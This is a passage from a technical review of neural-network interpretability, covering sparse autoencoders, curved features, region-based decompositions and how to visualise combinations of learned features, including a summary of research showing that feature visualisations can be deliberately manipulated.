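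A language model can also spread a relation over several tokens. One token's vector might contain a pointer to another token's position. A factorisation might then return an atom for "linked to the seventh token", which gives the other token's position but not its content. Alternatively, two tokens that belong together might share an identity tag. A fixed matrix extracts the tag from each token's vector, and a match means that the tokens are bound. The tags may be arbitrary and change from text to text, so an atom for a particular tag would have no stable meaning. Detecting a match requires comparing two rows of the activation matrix, but a factorisation describes each row separately.

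Wattenberg and Viégas suggest applying dictionary learning to the differences between tokens' vectors. These differences may encode relations between tokens, since in BERT, after a suitable linear transformation, the squared distance between two words' vectors approximates the number of steps between them in the sentence's grammatical tree.

### Features that need more than one direction

Some features don't fit on a single direction even when there is only one object. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, define a feature with several dimensions as reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude are roughly independent, so a "location" feature would be reducible. A circle is not, because a point's horizontal position restricts its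 vertical position however one turns the axes. (Real data rarely meet these conditions exactly, so the researchers use scores for how nearly a feature meets them.)

The days of the week form such a circle in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, in calendar order. If the days were evenly spaced on a perfect circle, adding "Monday" and "Wednesday" would give a vector that points exactly towards "Tuesday" and is about 1.25 times as long. The sum would therefore represent a third day instead of the pair.

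Two directions at right angles can describe every point on the circle, but only if their coefficients can be negative. With non-negative coefficients, as in an SAE, you need at least three atoms. Sparsity favours using more, because if each atom covers a short stretch of the circle, only one or two need to be active at a time. Each atom may have a clear label, such as "Tuesday", but a list of the labels doesn't show that the days form a cycle.

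Engels and colleagues found the circles by grouping SAE atoms that point in similar directions, rebuilding the activations from one group at a time and applying PCA to the result. In GPT-2, this produced circles for days of the week, months and the years of the twentieth century. The circle usually appeared in the second and third components. The first component measured how strongly the feature was present, so the full shape is closer to a cone. This component may correspond to the neurons that all seven day atoms shared in the semi-NMF study, although the two studies used different sizes of GPT-2.

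To test whether models use the circles, the team gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 questions about days and 143 of 144 about months correctly, while Mistral 7B got 31 and 125 right. The team then moved the starting day's representation to another day's place on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation vector with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole layer's activations did. GPT-2 answered only 8 of the questions about days correctly, so having a circle doesn't mean that a model can calculate with it.

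Cutting curves into pieces could also use up atoms. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on points from an artificial circle. SAEs with more atoms cut the circle into shorter arcs and had slightly lower training error. In a simulation where cutting the most common feature more finely kept reducing the error, an SAE with 100 million atoms found only 3 million features. But when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, extra atoms soon stopped helping. Real features may well vary in this way, as the cone suggests, and Michaud and colleagues leave open whether the problem occurs in practice.

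Real SAEs don't seem to divide curves cleanly into arcs. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found curves for age, temperature, colour and days in Llama 3.1 8B. Some atoms cover short stretches of a curve, while others overlap and respond to much of it. When the researchers moved activations gradually from the average for "Wednesday" to the average for "Thursday", the model's predictions changed smoothly. Pushing along a single atom instead can take the activations off the curve, which may be one reason steering with single atoms often works badly. The curves may also help explain why different training runs return different atoms, since there are many equally good places to cut a curve.

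### Regions with their own directions

*From Directions to Regions* replaces a single list of atoms with a mixture of factor analysers, an older statistical model. It divides activation space into regions, each with a centre and a few directions of its own:

activation vector ≈ centre of the region + z₁ × local direction 1 + … + z₁₀ × local direction 10

The amounts z₁ to z₁₀ can be negative. Training starts from k-means clusters, then adjusts the centres and local directions together to maximise the probability of the observed activations under the model. Each activation vector gets a probability of belonging to each region, and usually one region has most of the probability.

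The team trained mixtures with 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions on 100 million activation vectors from the residual streams of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. One broad region in Llama covers film and television genres, and its local directions separate fantasy, television series and detective stories. A narrow region covers the word "National", with directions for sports leagues, government bodies and historic registers. Larger themes span several regions. Of the 670 regions tested, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours.

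The main test of causal effect was whether replacing part of an activation vector changed the model's answer as intended, for example by making it place a city on another continent. The table gives accuracy in per cent. DAS is a supervised method that learns a direction or subspace for the specific task.

| Model and variable | PCA | SAE | Mixture | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma: continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
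| Gemma: language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma: country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma: position of the right answer | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 92.0 |
| Llama: continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| Llama: language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 69.1 |
| Llama: country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 64.1 |
| Llama: position of the right answer | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 91.7 |

The mixture beat the SAEs on every task. Part of its lead may come from the data, because the team fitted it to the benchmark's own training examples, while the SAEs were large and general-purpose. For Gemma, using only the mixture's centres made no difference on continents, languages and countries, but it cut accuracy on the position of the right answer from 80% to 39%.

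The researchers also estimated how much of each reconstruction people could understand, weighting each part by its length. The mixture scored 0.96 and the SAEs 0.29, but the criteria differed. An SAE atom counted as interpretable if its published description fitted the context. The mixture's local part counted if the activation vector's nearest neighbours within the region shared a concept that distant ones lacked, which didn't require anyone to name a direction.

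The mixture's parts are less reusable than a good list of atoms. In the layer with ten colours and ten shapes, twenty directions are enough. A mixture might instead use one region per colour and describe shape by local directions. Each region then needs nine directions to tell ten shapes apart, for a total of 10 centres and 90 local directions. The direction from square to circle may be the same in the red and blue regions, but the model doesn't record that, and it cannot use what it learned about blue circles to represent red ones. Within a region, the local directions can be rotated freely, as in PCA when variances are equal, so only the space they span is meaningful.

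### Sums of averages in a vision transformer

*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) keeps more of the idea of recombination in its proposal for vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them as tokens. It suggests that each token's activation vector in DINOv2 is a sum of several weighted averages, each taken over a different group of landmarks, or archetypes. The weights within a group are never negative and add up to 1, so each average is a convex mixture. For example, a token might be close to "rabbit" among the animals, "brown" among the colours and "fluffy" among the textures.

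For coloured shapes, one group would contain the colours and another the shapes. A red circle would take all its colour weight from "red", and a purple one might take half from "red" and half from "blue". This is like the compositional code, but it also represents red and blue as alternatives. It also implies that steering has a natural limit, because pushing an activation past "red" only takes it away from anything the network normally produces.

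Attention gives some support to the idea that activations are sums of convex mixtures of landmarks. Each head in an attention layer outputs a convex mixture of vectors computed from the tokens, and the layer transforms the heads' outputs and adds them up. But the vectors being mixed differ from image to image, so this doesn't show that all images share the same landmarks.

In the main experiment, about ten archetypes per image rebuilt the tokens at least as well as an SAE with 32,000 atoms. But the archetypes were specific to each image, like the neuron groups of 2018, whereas the SAE had to use the same atoms for every image. The test also used only one group of archetypes, so it supports describing tokens as averages of archetypes, but not as sums of several such averages. Fel and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say other geometries could produce the same patterns.

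Fel and colleagues also prove that the parts are not generally recoverable from one layer's activations. For example, adding every point of an equilateral triangle to every point of the same triangle upside down gives a regular hexagon, and adding three line segments can give the same hexagon. Someone who saw only the hexagon couldn't tell whether it came from two groups of three landmarks or three groups of two. They suggest using attention weights and earlier layers to find out which.

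### Structure that the network may not use

Some interpretability researchers object to all methods that analyse only one layer's activations, whether they return directions, regions or mixtures, because these methods may find patterns that the network does not use. For example, a network might receive pairs of numbers that always lie on a complicated curve but process the two numbers separately. The curve would show up in the activations because it was in the data, and a researcher might mistake it for something the network had learned.

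Suppose two networks have identical activations for the coloured shapes in one layer, which has a neuron each for red, blue, circle and square. In the first network, the next layer uses colour and shape separately, so the natural parts are "red" and "circle". In the second, the next layer has one neuron for each object, which responds only when both the object's colour and its shape are present, so the natural part is "red circle". The activation matrices are the same, so no factorisation of them could give the right parts for both networks.

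A layer may also contain by-products of a calculation. For example, ten neurons might each compute a simple bent-line function of a number, so that a weighted sum of their outputs approximates the number's square. The next layer uses only that sum, which is one direction in a ten-dimensional space. PCA or an SAE would probably return other directions, which could look meaningful because they also change with the number.

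Researchers can check their results by intervening, but interventions are better at ruling out irrelevant directions than at confirming exact ones. If changing a direction changes the output as expected, the network must be using something in that direction, as the experiments with the circle of days suggest. But changing a direction that only overlaps with the one the network uses will often have a similar effect.

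Defenders also argue that the parts can be useful without matching the network's own units. They say that knowing a layer represents red squares is valuable whether or not the layer treats "red" as a separate unit, and that the effect of redness can be calculated from the effects of "red square" and "red circle". Critics answer that the neurons also contain all this information, and that the purpose of a decomposition is to find the right units. The defenders' argument may be good enough for monitoring what a model represents, but it is less convincing for determining whether parts combine, because that depends on what later layers do with them.

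### What gradients and weights could add

Gradients can distinguish the two networks with identical activations. In the first, the gradient of the "red" output involves only the red neuron, and the gradient of the "circle" output involves only the circle neuron. In the second, the gradient of the "red circle" output involves both neurons when the input is a red circle. Factorising the gradients would therefore return separate attributes for the first network and whole objects for the second. In the example with the square of a number, the gradient for every input points along the one direction that matters.

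But a gradient measures only the effect of small changes. In the second network, the "red circle" neuron stays off for a red square, so its gradient there is zero, although a large enough change would switch it on. The results also depend on which output the researcher chooses, and a gradient does not show what a direction represents.

The weights determine how the network responds to every possible input, including combinations missing from the data. If the next layer has only one neuron, its weights are exactly the direction it responds to. But a real layer feeds thousands of neurons, and their weights give thousands of overlapping directions without showing which ones are used together on actual inputs. Researchers still need examples to learn that a direction means "red". Transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input, capture some information about what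 the network computes. Their training also rewards sparsity, though, so they may still learn one feature for "red circle" instead of separate features for "red" and "circle".

### The case for staying with sums

Most of the richer models still add directions. Slots add transformed copies of features, a point on the circle of days is a sum of two directions in positive or negative amounts, and a mixture of factor analysers adds local directions to a centre. These models change which directions may occur together and in what amounts. Sums also suit the linear readouts of the next layer, and they have worked well for independent attributes of a single object. For example, CCE recovered the colour and shape directions almost perfectly.

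It isn't clear how often sums of single directions fail. Engels and colleagues found few interpretable features with several dimensions and didn't know whether such features are rare or their method missed them. Bhalla and colleagues consider curved features ubiquitous, but they looked at concepts that vary continuously, such as temperature and age. Finding curves there doesn't show what share of all features are curved.

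The richer models are also harder to interpret. An atom can have one label that applies to every input, whereas the meaning of a local direction in a mixture of factor analysers depends on its region. The largest mixture has 32,000 centres and 320,000 local directions. Interpreting the circle of days requires knowing both the plane it lies in and the order of the days.

A compromise is to fit ordinary atoms first and then look for groups among them, as Engels and colleagues did. Bhalla and colleagues group atoms by whether they tend to be active together or to exclude one another, rather than by their directions, so they can also find curves whose atoms point in quite different directions. Grouping atoms keeps their individual labels and recovers some of the structure between them. Bhalla and colleagues consider it unreliable because many atoms respond to a mixture of things, but they think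 it is the best option until better methods exist.

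## Why is composition hard to show in a picture?

Suppose a factorisation has returned 100 atoms for a layer. Each atom has a clear meaning, the atoms add up as they should, and the same 100 serve for every image. A page has room for a small picture of each atom, but it would not show which atoms the network uses together, what their sums look like, or which sums mean something that the parts don't suggest.

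### Too many combinations for a page

The 100 atoms form 4,950 pairs, 161,700 sets of three and about 75 million sets of five. Viewing all the sets of five at one picture per second, without a break, would take 2.4 years. If each of the five atoms could also be weak or strong, there would be 2.4 billion versions. Most combinations never occur, so a display could leave them out, as the activation atlas does. Readers then have to guess what the missing ones would look like.

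A page also has only two dimensions, which is enough for two attributes. In a table with ten colours as rows and ten shapes as columns, all the red objects share a row and all the circles share a column. If the blue cone were missing, a reader could work it out from the rest of its row and column. A third attribute would need a stack of tables, and a fourth would need several stacks.

A flat map has the same limit. With a hundred atoms, each set of three shares two atoms with 291 other sets, but a cell in a square grid touches only eight others. If the atoms are at right angles and used in equal amounts, all 291 sets are equally similar to the first one, so which of them are placed next to it is arbitrary. Mapping the atoms themselves is no easier, because a hundred atoms of equal length at right angles are all the same distance apart, and at most three points on a flat page can be equally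 far from each other.

### What the existing displays show

Some displays show a sum directly. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert optimised one image for two neurons at once. A "black and white" neuron plus a "mosaic" neuron gave a black-and-white mosaic. They also made sequences of images by gradually shifting the weight in the score from one neuron to another. An extra term in the score keeps lower-layer activations similar from image to image, and the images share some parameters so that objects line up.

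These diagrams show what two parts look like together, but only for pairs that the researchers chose, and the researchers point out that hundreds of directions interact in a real network. The images also don't always show where the parts combine. The score for a channel covers all positions, so an image could score highly with one feature on the left and the other on the right. In the sequences, some of the smoothness comes from the extra term and the shared parameters instead of from the network.

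*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* mentions the other partial attempt, a "neuron activation grid", but doesn't describe it. A grid with one set of neurons along each side could show every pair between the two sets, but it would have no side for a third set.

Other displays start from a combination that occurred and show its parts. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* introduces "semantic dictionaries", which list the strongest neurons at one position of a photograph, each with its feature visualisation. The same format would work for atoms. Where the heatmaps of two neuron groups overlap, both groups are active at the same position. But these displays show only combinations from the photograph, and a reader can't swap one part for another to see what changes.

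A map can also focus on a single feature. *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) proposes an "attribution atlas", which shows the various ways images excite or inhibit one feature. The atlas shows the feature in many settings, but a reader needs a separate map for every feature.

### Maps of atoms show similarity

SAEs return far more than 100 atoms, and researchers often lay them out with UMAP. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which examines language models that detect suicidal thoughts in text, plots each atom as a point and calls the resulting map exploratory and qualitative.

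Such a map places atoms with similar directions near each other, but it does not show which atoms combine. In the study of coloured objects, directions for different attributes, such as "red" and "sphere", were roughly at right angles, so a map based on direction would not tend to place "red" closer to "sphere" than to any unrelated atom. Neighbouring atoms on the map are more likely to be variants of one thing than parts of a whole.

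The maps can also misrepresent similarity. In *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025) found two atoms for "music album" that were nearest neighbours in the original space, but UMAP distorted how close they were. Their tool adds a graph made with ball mapper, a method that covers the atoms with overlapping balls in the original space, draws one node per ball, and connects two nodes if their balls share an atom. A line can connect nodes that are far apart on the page, so the graph doesn't have to show every relationship by distance.

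The tool also shows only atoms related to a chosen set of words, because each layer studied in Gemma 2 2B has about 65,000 atoms. In one example, a node contained atoms for sugar, honey and bees, which connected food with animals. In another, a path led from mathematics to computer science. These are a few selected cases, and the choice of atoms relies on descriptions written by a language model. A line in the graph means that atoms are similar. It doesn't show that the network adds them or what their sum would represent.

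### Painting with concepts

A reader who can build combinations doesn't need a page that lists them all. Carter and colleagues imagined using an atlas as a palette, letting someone dip a brush into a "tree" activation and paint with it. In 2025, the interpretability company Goodfire released a tool close to this idea, Paint With Ember, and explained how it works in *Painting with concepts using diffusion model latents*.

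The tool uses SDXL-Turbo, an image generator that turns random noise into a picture in one to four steps. Goodfire chose a layer that largely determines the main elements of the foreground and background. This layer divides the image into a 16 by 16 grid of patches, with one activation vector per patch.

1. An SAE with 10,240 atoms describes each vector, using about ten atoms per patch on average. Hundreds of atoms may be active across the whole image, which is too many to edit by hand.
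2. The coefficients form a table with 256 rows and 10,240 columns. They are never negative, so the program can apply NMF to them. It usually looks for three to eight groups, which Goodfire calls factors. Each factor is a weighted sum of SAE atoms.
3. A language model that can process images labels the factors. For one picture, the labels were "background trees", "galloping horse" and "grassy field".
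4. The user paints, moves or erases a factor on a canvas, which changes how strongly it is present in each patch. The user can also change the weights of the atoms inside a factor, for example to make a boat less like a sailboat and more like a ship with large sails.
5. The tool puts the edited activations into the generator, which draws a new image.

Here NMF is applied to the coefficients of an SAE instead of the neurons' activations. The SAE's atoms are the same for every image, but the factors vary between images. In the picture of the horse, nothing else gallops and the horse does nothing else, so nothing in the picture would lead NMF to separate "galloping" from "horse". The factor is probably a conjunction atom that fits only this picture, like "furry eye" in the earlier example.

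Many edits, such as painting a horse beside some trees, don't test whether directions combine at one position, because they put the factors in different patches. Adding an atom to an existing subject is a better test. When Goodfire took an atom for an animal opening its mouth and painted it onto a dragon, the dragon opened its mouth. An atom for putting one's hands on one's face in distress made a monkey use its paws and a Minecraft character use its block-shaped arms. The later layers evidently combined the atom with the subject instead of adding human hands. An atom for fighting, painted between two animals, made them face each other and bare their teeth, so its effect extended beyond the painted area.

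Another example shows how hard it can be to predict a whole from one of its parts. Goodfire's SAE has no atom for a complete cat's head, but it has atoms for cats' eyes, the fur around a cat's face and close-ups of faces. Painting with a factor that blends several of these atoms produced a cat's head, but using only the factor's strongest atom produced a different creature.

Goodfire supports these claims with selected examples. It mentions user testing only to explain that the public version limits text prompts to the picture's style because people enjoyed the tool more that way. It doesn't report how many people took part, how often a combination worked, or whether people could predict the result.

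### What the generator adds

A generator learns to draw convincing pictures, so it fills in details that the painted activations don't specify. According to Goodfire, when the model is prompted for a particular person, the painted layer contains only general features of a human face, and later layers add the details that make the person recognisable. A reader who saw a familiar face in the finished picture might wrongly conclude that the painted layer represented it.

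In Paint With Ember, the network being studied also generates the picture, so the picture at least shows how the network's later layers respond to the sum. A classifier such as InceptionV1 can't generate images, so we would need a separate generator to turn its activations into realistic pictures. *Feature Visualization* warns that it may then be unclear what came from the network and what came from the model of realistic images. A generator trained on many red circles might draw one even if the classifier's activations represented only "red".

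Some atoms are also harder to show in a picture than others. Goodfire's SAE has an atom that is active only in the four corners of an image and another that is active along the top edge. Goodfire drew an icon for each atom by steering the generator towards it, but the icons for such atoms were often misleading or impossible to interpret, because a position has no appearance of its own.

Later work at the company shows more of the variation within one concept. In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun replace single atoms with blocks of directions that turn on together. They laid a grid over one block in Stable Diffusion XL and generated an image at each point. Across the grid for hats, the angle of the brim, the shape of the crown and the hat's orientation change smoothly. A flat grid suits this task fairly well, because most blocks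 they found in the image network DINOv3 effectively use only two to four dimensions. But the grid shows how hats differ, not what happens when the network combines "hat" with something else.

Tools for painting with activations still seem uncommon. *A Design Space of Visual Interfaces for Generative Image Models* (2026) compares 51 interfaces and lists painting directly on a generator's internal feature maps as an opportunity for new work. It also notes that equal steps in activation space usually don't look equally large to people. In any display with a slider for each atom, setting two atoms to half strength might therefore produce a picture in which one seems complete and the other absent.

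### Sums that no real input produces

A picture of a sum can mislead if the network never produces that activation vector from real inputs. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) tested whether sums of SAE atoms behave like real activations in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*. They moved an activation vector in an early layer of GPT-2 Small towards a target in up to 100 small steps and noted when the final layer changed fastest.

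| Target | Step with the fastest change (average) |
|---|---|
| Real activation vector | 41.1 |
| Sum of atoms with matched frequency and angles | 43.5 |
| Sum of atoms with matched frequency | 49.6 |
| Random point with the same average and covariance | 52.5 |

To make the sums with matched frequency, the researchers replaced each active atom in a real activation vector with another that is about equally rare. The network responded to these sums less like real activations and more like random points. Matching the angles between the strongest atom and the others made the response much more like the response to real activations. Part of the difference between the two kinds of sum arises because those with matched frequency were further from the starting point. In a second test, small changes to a real activation vector had little effect on the final layer, while small changes to either kind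 of sum had more. Real activations therefore seem to follow rules about which atoms occur together.

Curved features cause a related problem. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes a language model whose predictions followed a bell curve. Moving its activations in a straight line from those for an average prediction of 300 towards those for 700 spread the predictions too widely by the time their average reached 500. Moving them along a curve through the activations for the averages in between kept the predictions in the right shape. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) defines this kind of steering generally. A display could use this method to avoid unnatural activations, but it would then no longer show sums.

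Feature visualisation can hide such problems because it returns an image even when no image matches the target activation vector. The result for "red" plus "blue" at the same position might be purple, striped or unrecognisable, and the picture doesn't show how good the match is. A display could print next to each picture the cosine between the target and the picture's own activation vector. But it shouldn't leave out every unfamiliar sum, because new combinations are what the atlas failed to show.

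### How reliable are optimised images?

Feature visualisation can also mislead for a single unit. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) showed how to make this happen deliberately. They added a small circuit to InceptionV1, containing a classifier that distinguishes photographs from the synthetic images that feature visualisation produces. The circuit's output copies a unit that responds to feathers when the input is a photograph, and one that responds to doughnuts when the input is synthetic. Its feature visualisation therefore shows a doughnut, although it responds to feathers in photographs. Altering all the visualisations in the last layer this way reduced the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

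Researchers made the visualisations of all 512 units in a ResNet50 layer look nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy. They added units that are inactive for photographs and respond only to the unusually strong activations that optimised images cause.

Most networks don't contain such tricks, so the researchers also tested an ordinary InceptionV1. For each class, they measured how similarly photographs and the optimised image activate each layer. They scaled this similarity so that 0 is the similarity between photographs from different classes, and 1 is the similarity between photographs from the same class. It stayed close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. They conclude that these images don't explain how the network processes photographs.

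This test covered only images optimised for the final classes. Images for atoms or atlas cells are optimised for a middle layer, so if the optimisation succeeds, their activations should resemble those of photographs at least in that layer. But the earlier layers may still produce those activations differently than they do for photographs.

Geirhos and colleagues also prove a limit on what we can infer about a unit from the images that activate it most and least. If we know the unit's highest and lowest activations, we can guess the midpoint for any new image and never be wrong by more than half the range. For neural networks in general, no way of interpreting the two images can guarantee a better prediction, or even guarantee correctly telling whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

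A small example shows why this matters for composition. Let x be how red an object is and y how circular, both from 0 to 1, and consider two units:

unit P = 0.9x + 0.1y

unit Q = 0.1x + 0.9y

P and Q both have a maximum of 1 for a red circle and a minimum of 0 for an object that is neither red nor circular, so perfectly optimised images for them would be the same. But for a red square, P is 0.9 and Q is 0.1. A unit that multiplies x and y, and so responds only to objects that are both red and circular, also has its maximum at the red circle. We therefore can't work out from one picture which of the three units we have.

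The theorem rules out guarantees but not good guesses, and researchers can look at more than one picture. In *Feature Visualization*, an image for one neuron seemed to show the top of a dog's head. When the researchers optimised several images and required them to differ, they found that the neuron mostly responds to the texture of fur, and photographs broadly confirmed this. Geirhos and colleagues similarly recommend using feature visualisation to explore ideas rather than confirm them, and combining it with real examples. For a sum of atoms, that advice helps only if the combination occurs in the data, because otherwise there are no photographs to check the picture against.

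### Few atoms, many atoms or the same atoms

A display of composition should use few enough atoms for people to learn but enough to describe the activations accurately, and it should use the same atoms for every image. These aims conflict, and the examples so far balance them differently.

| Source of atoms | Number of atoms | Possible pairs | What shares the atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron groups in the dog and cat example | 6 | 15 | One photograph |
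| Factors in Paint With Ember | 3 to 8 | 3 to 28 | One image |
| CRAFT | 25 | 300 | One class of images |
| NMF on AlphaZero | 36 | 630 | All chess positions, for one layer |
| SAE in Paint With Ember | 10,240 | About 52 million | All images |

A small set of atoms can describe one photograph well because the photograph contains few things, but the same number of atoms would leave out most of what a million photographs contain. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* says that any grouping that makes the activations manageable for people loses information. It accepts the drawback of having separate groups for each image.

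Paint With Ember uses two levels to avoid this problem. Its SAE atoms stay fixed, and its factors give the user a few things to handle at a time. But the user mostly sees the factors, and someone who learns what "galloping horse" does in one picture still doesn't know how the network would combine galloping with a zebra. A tree of broad and narrow atoms, like the one for days of the week, could keep both levels fixed. A reader could then open one branch at a time, although atoms from different branches can still combine in too many ways to list.

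### A test for a display

A display of composition succeeds if people who have studied it can predict combinations it doesn't show. We could test this with a display of the 100 atoms.

1. Researchers choose a set of pairs and hide some of them. Every atom appears in at least a few of the pairs that remain visible.
2. Participants study the atoms and the visible pairs.
3. For each hidden pair, participants choose between several images. Some wrong answers contain only one of the two atoms.
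4. The network determines the right answer. For combinations that occur, researchers can find photographs whose activation vectors use both atoms. For others, they can add both directions and record how the output changes.

If the two atoms are "blue" and "cone", people can guess the answer from the words alone. A second group should therefore see only the names of the atoms, and the test should include pairs where the network departs from the ordinary meaning of the words. In CLIP, for example, the vector for "green house" shifted towards a greenhouse. The display is useful to the extent that people who see it do better than people who see only the names, especially on such pairs. A third group could study an activation atlas.

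Neither experiment tested this, because the one on CRAFT didn't cover combinations of atoms and the one on the meta-SAE tested a language model instead of people.

The patches in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, such as the baseball on the grey whale, come closer in one respect, because the researchers used the atlas to predict what the network would do and then checked. Their success rate rose to about half when they could choose the best corner and size for each patch. They also compared each patch with one made of random noise, to make sure it didn't work just by covering part of the original object. But the researchers had built the atlas and selected the patches themselves, and the baseball and the whale were at different positions in the image.

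*Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a pilot study of a display that shows how strongly each word in a prompt affects each part of an image while a generator removes the noise. Eight people with relevant technical backgrounds used it to compare when two concepts in one picture, "apple" and "red", became stable and to describe which dominated near the end. They gave several parts of the display median usefulness ratings of at least 4 out of 5. All the answers were visible in the display, so the study tested whether people could read it, not whether they could predict a pair it had left out.
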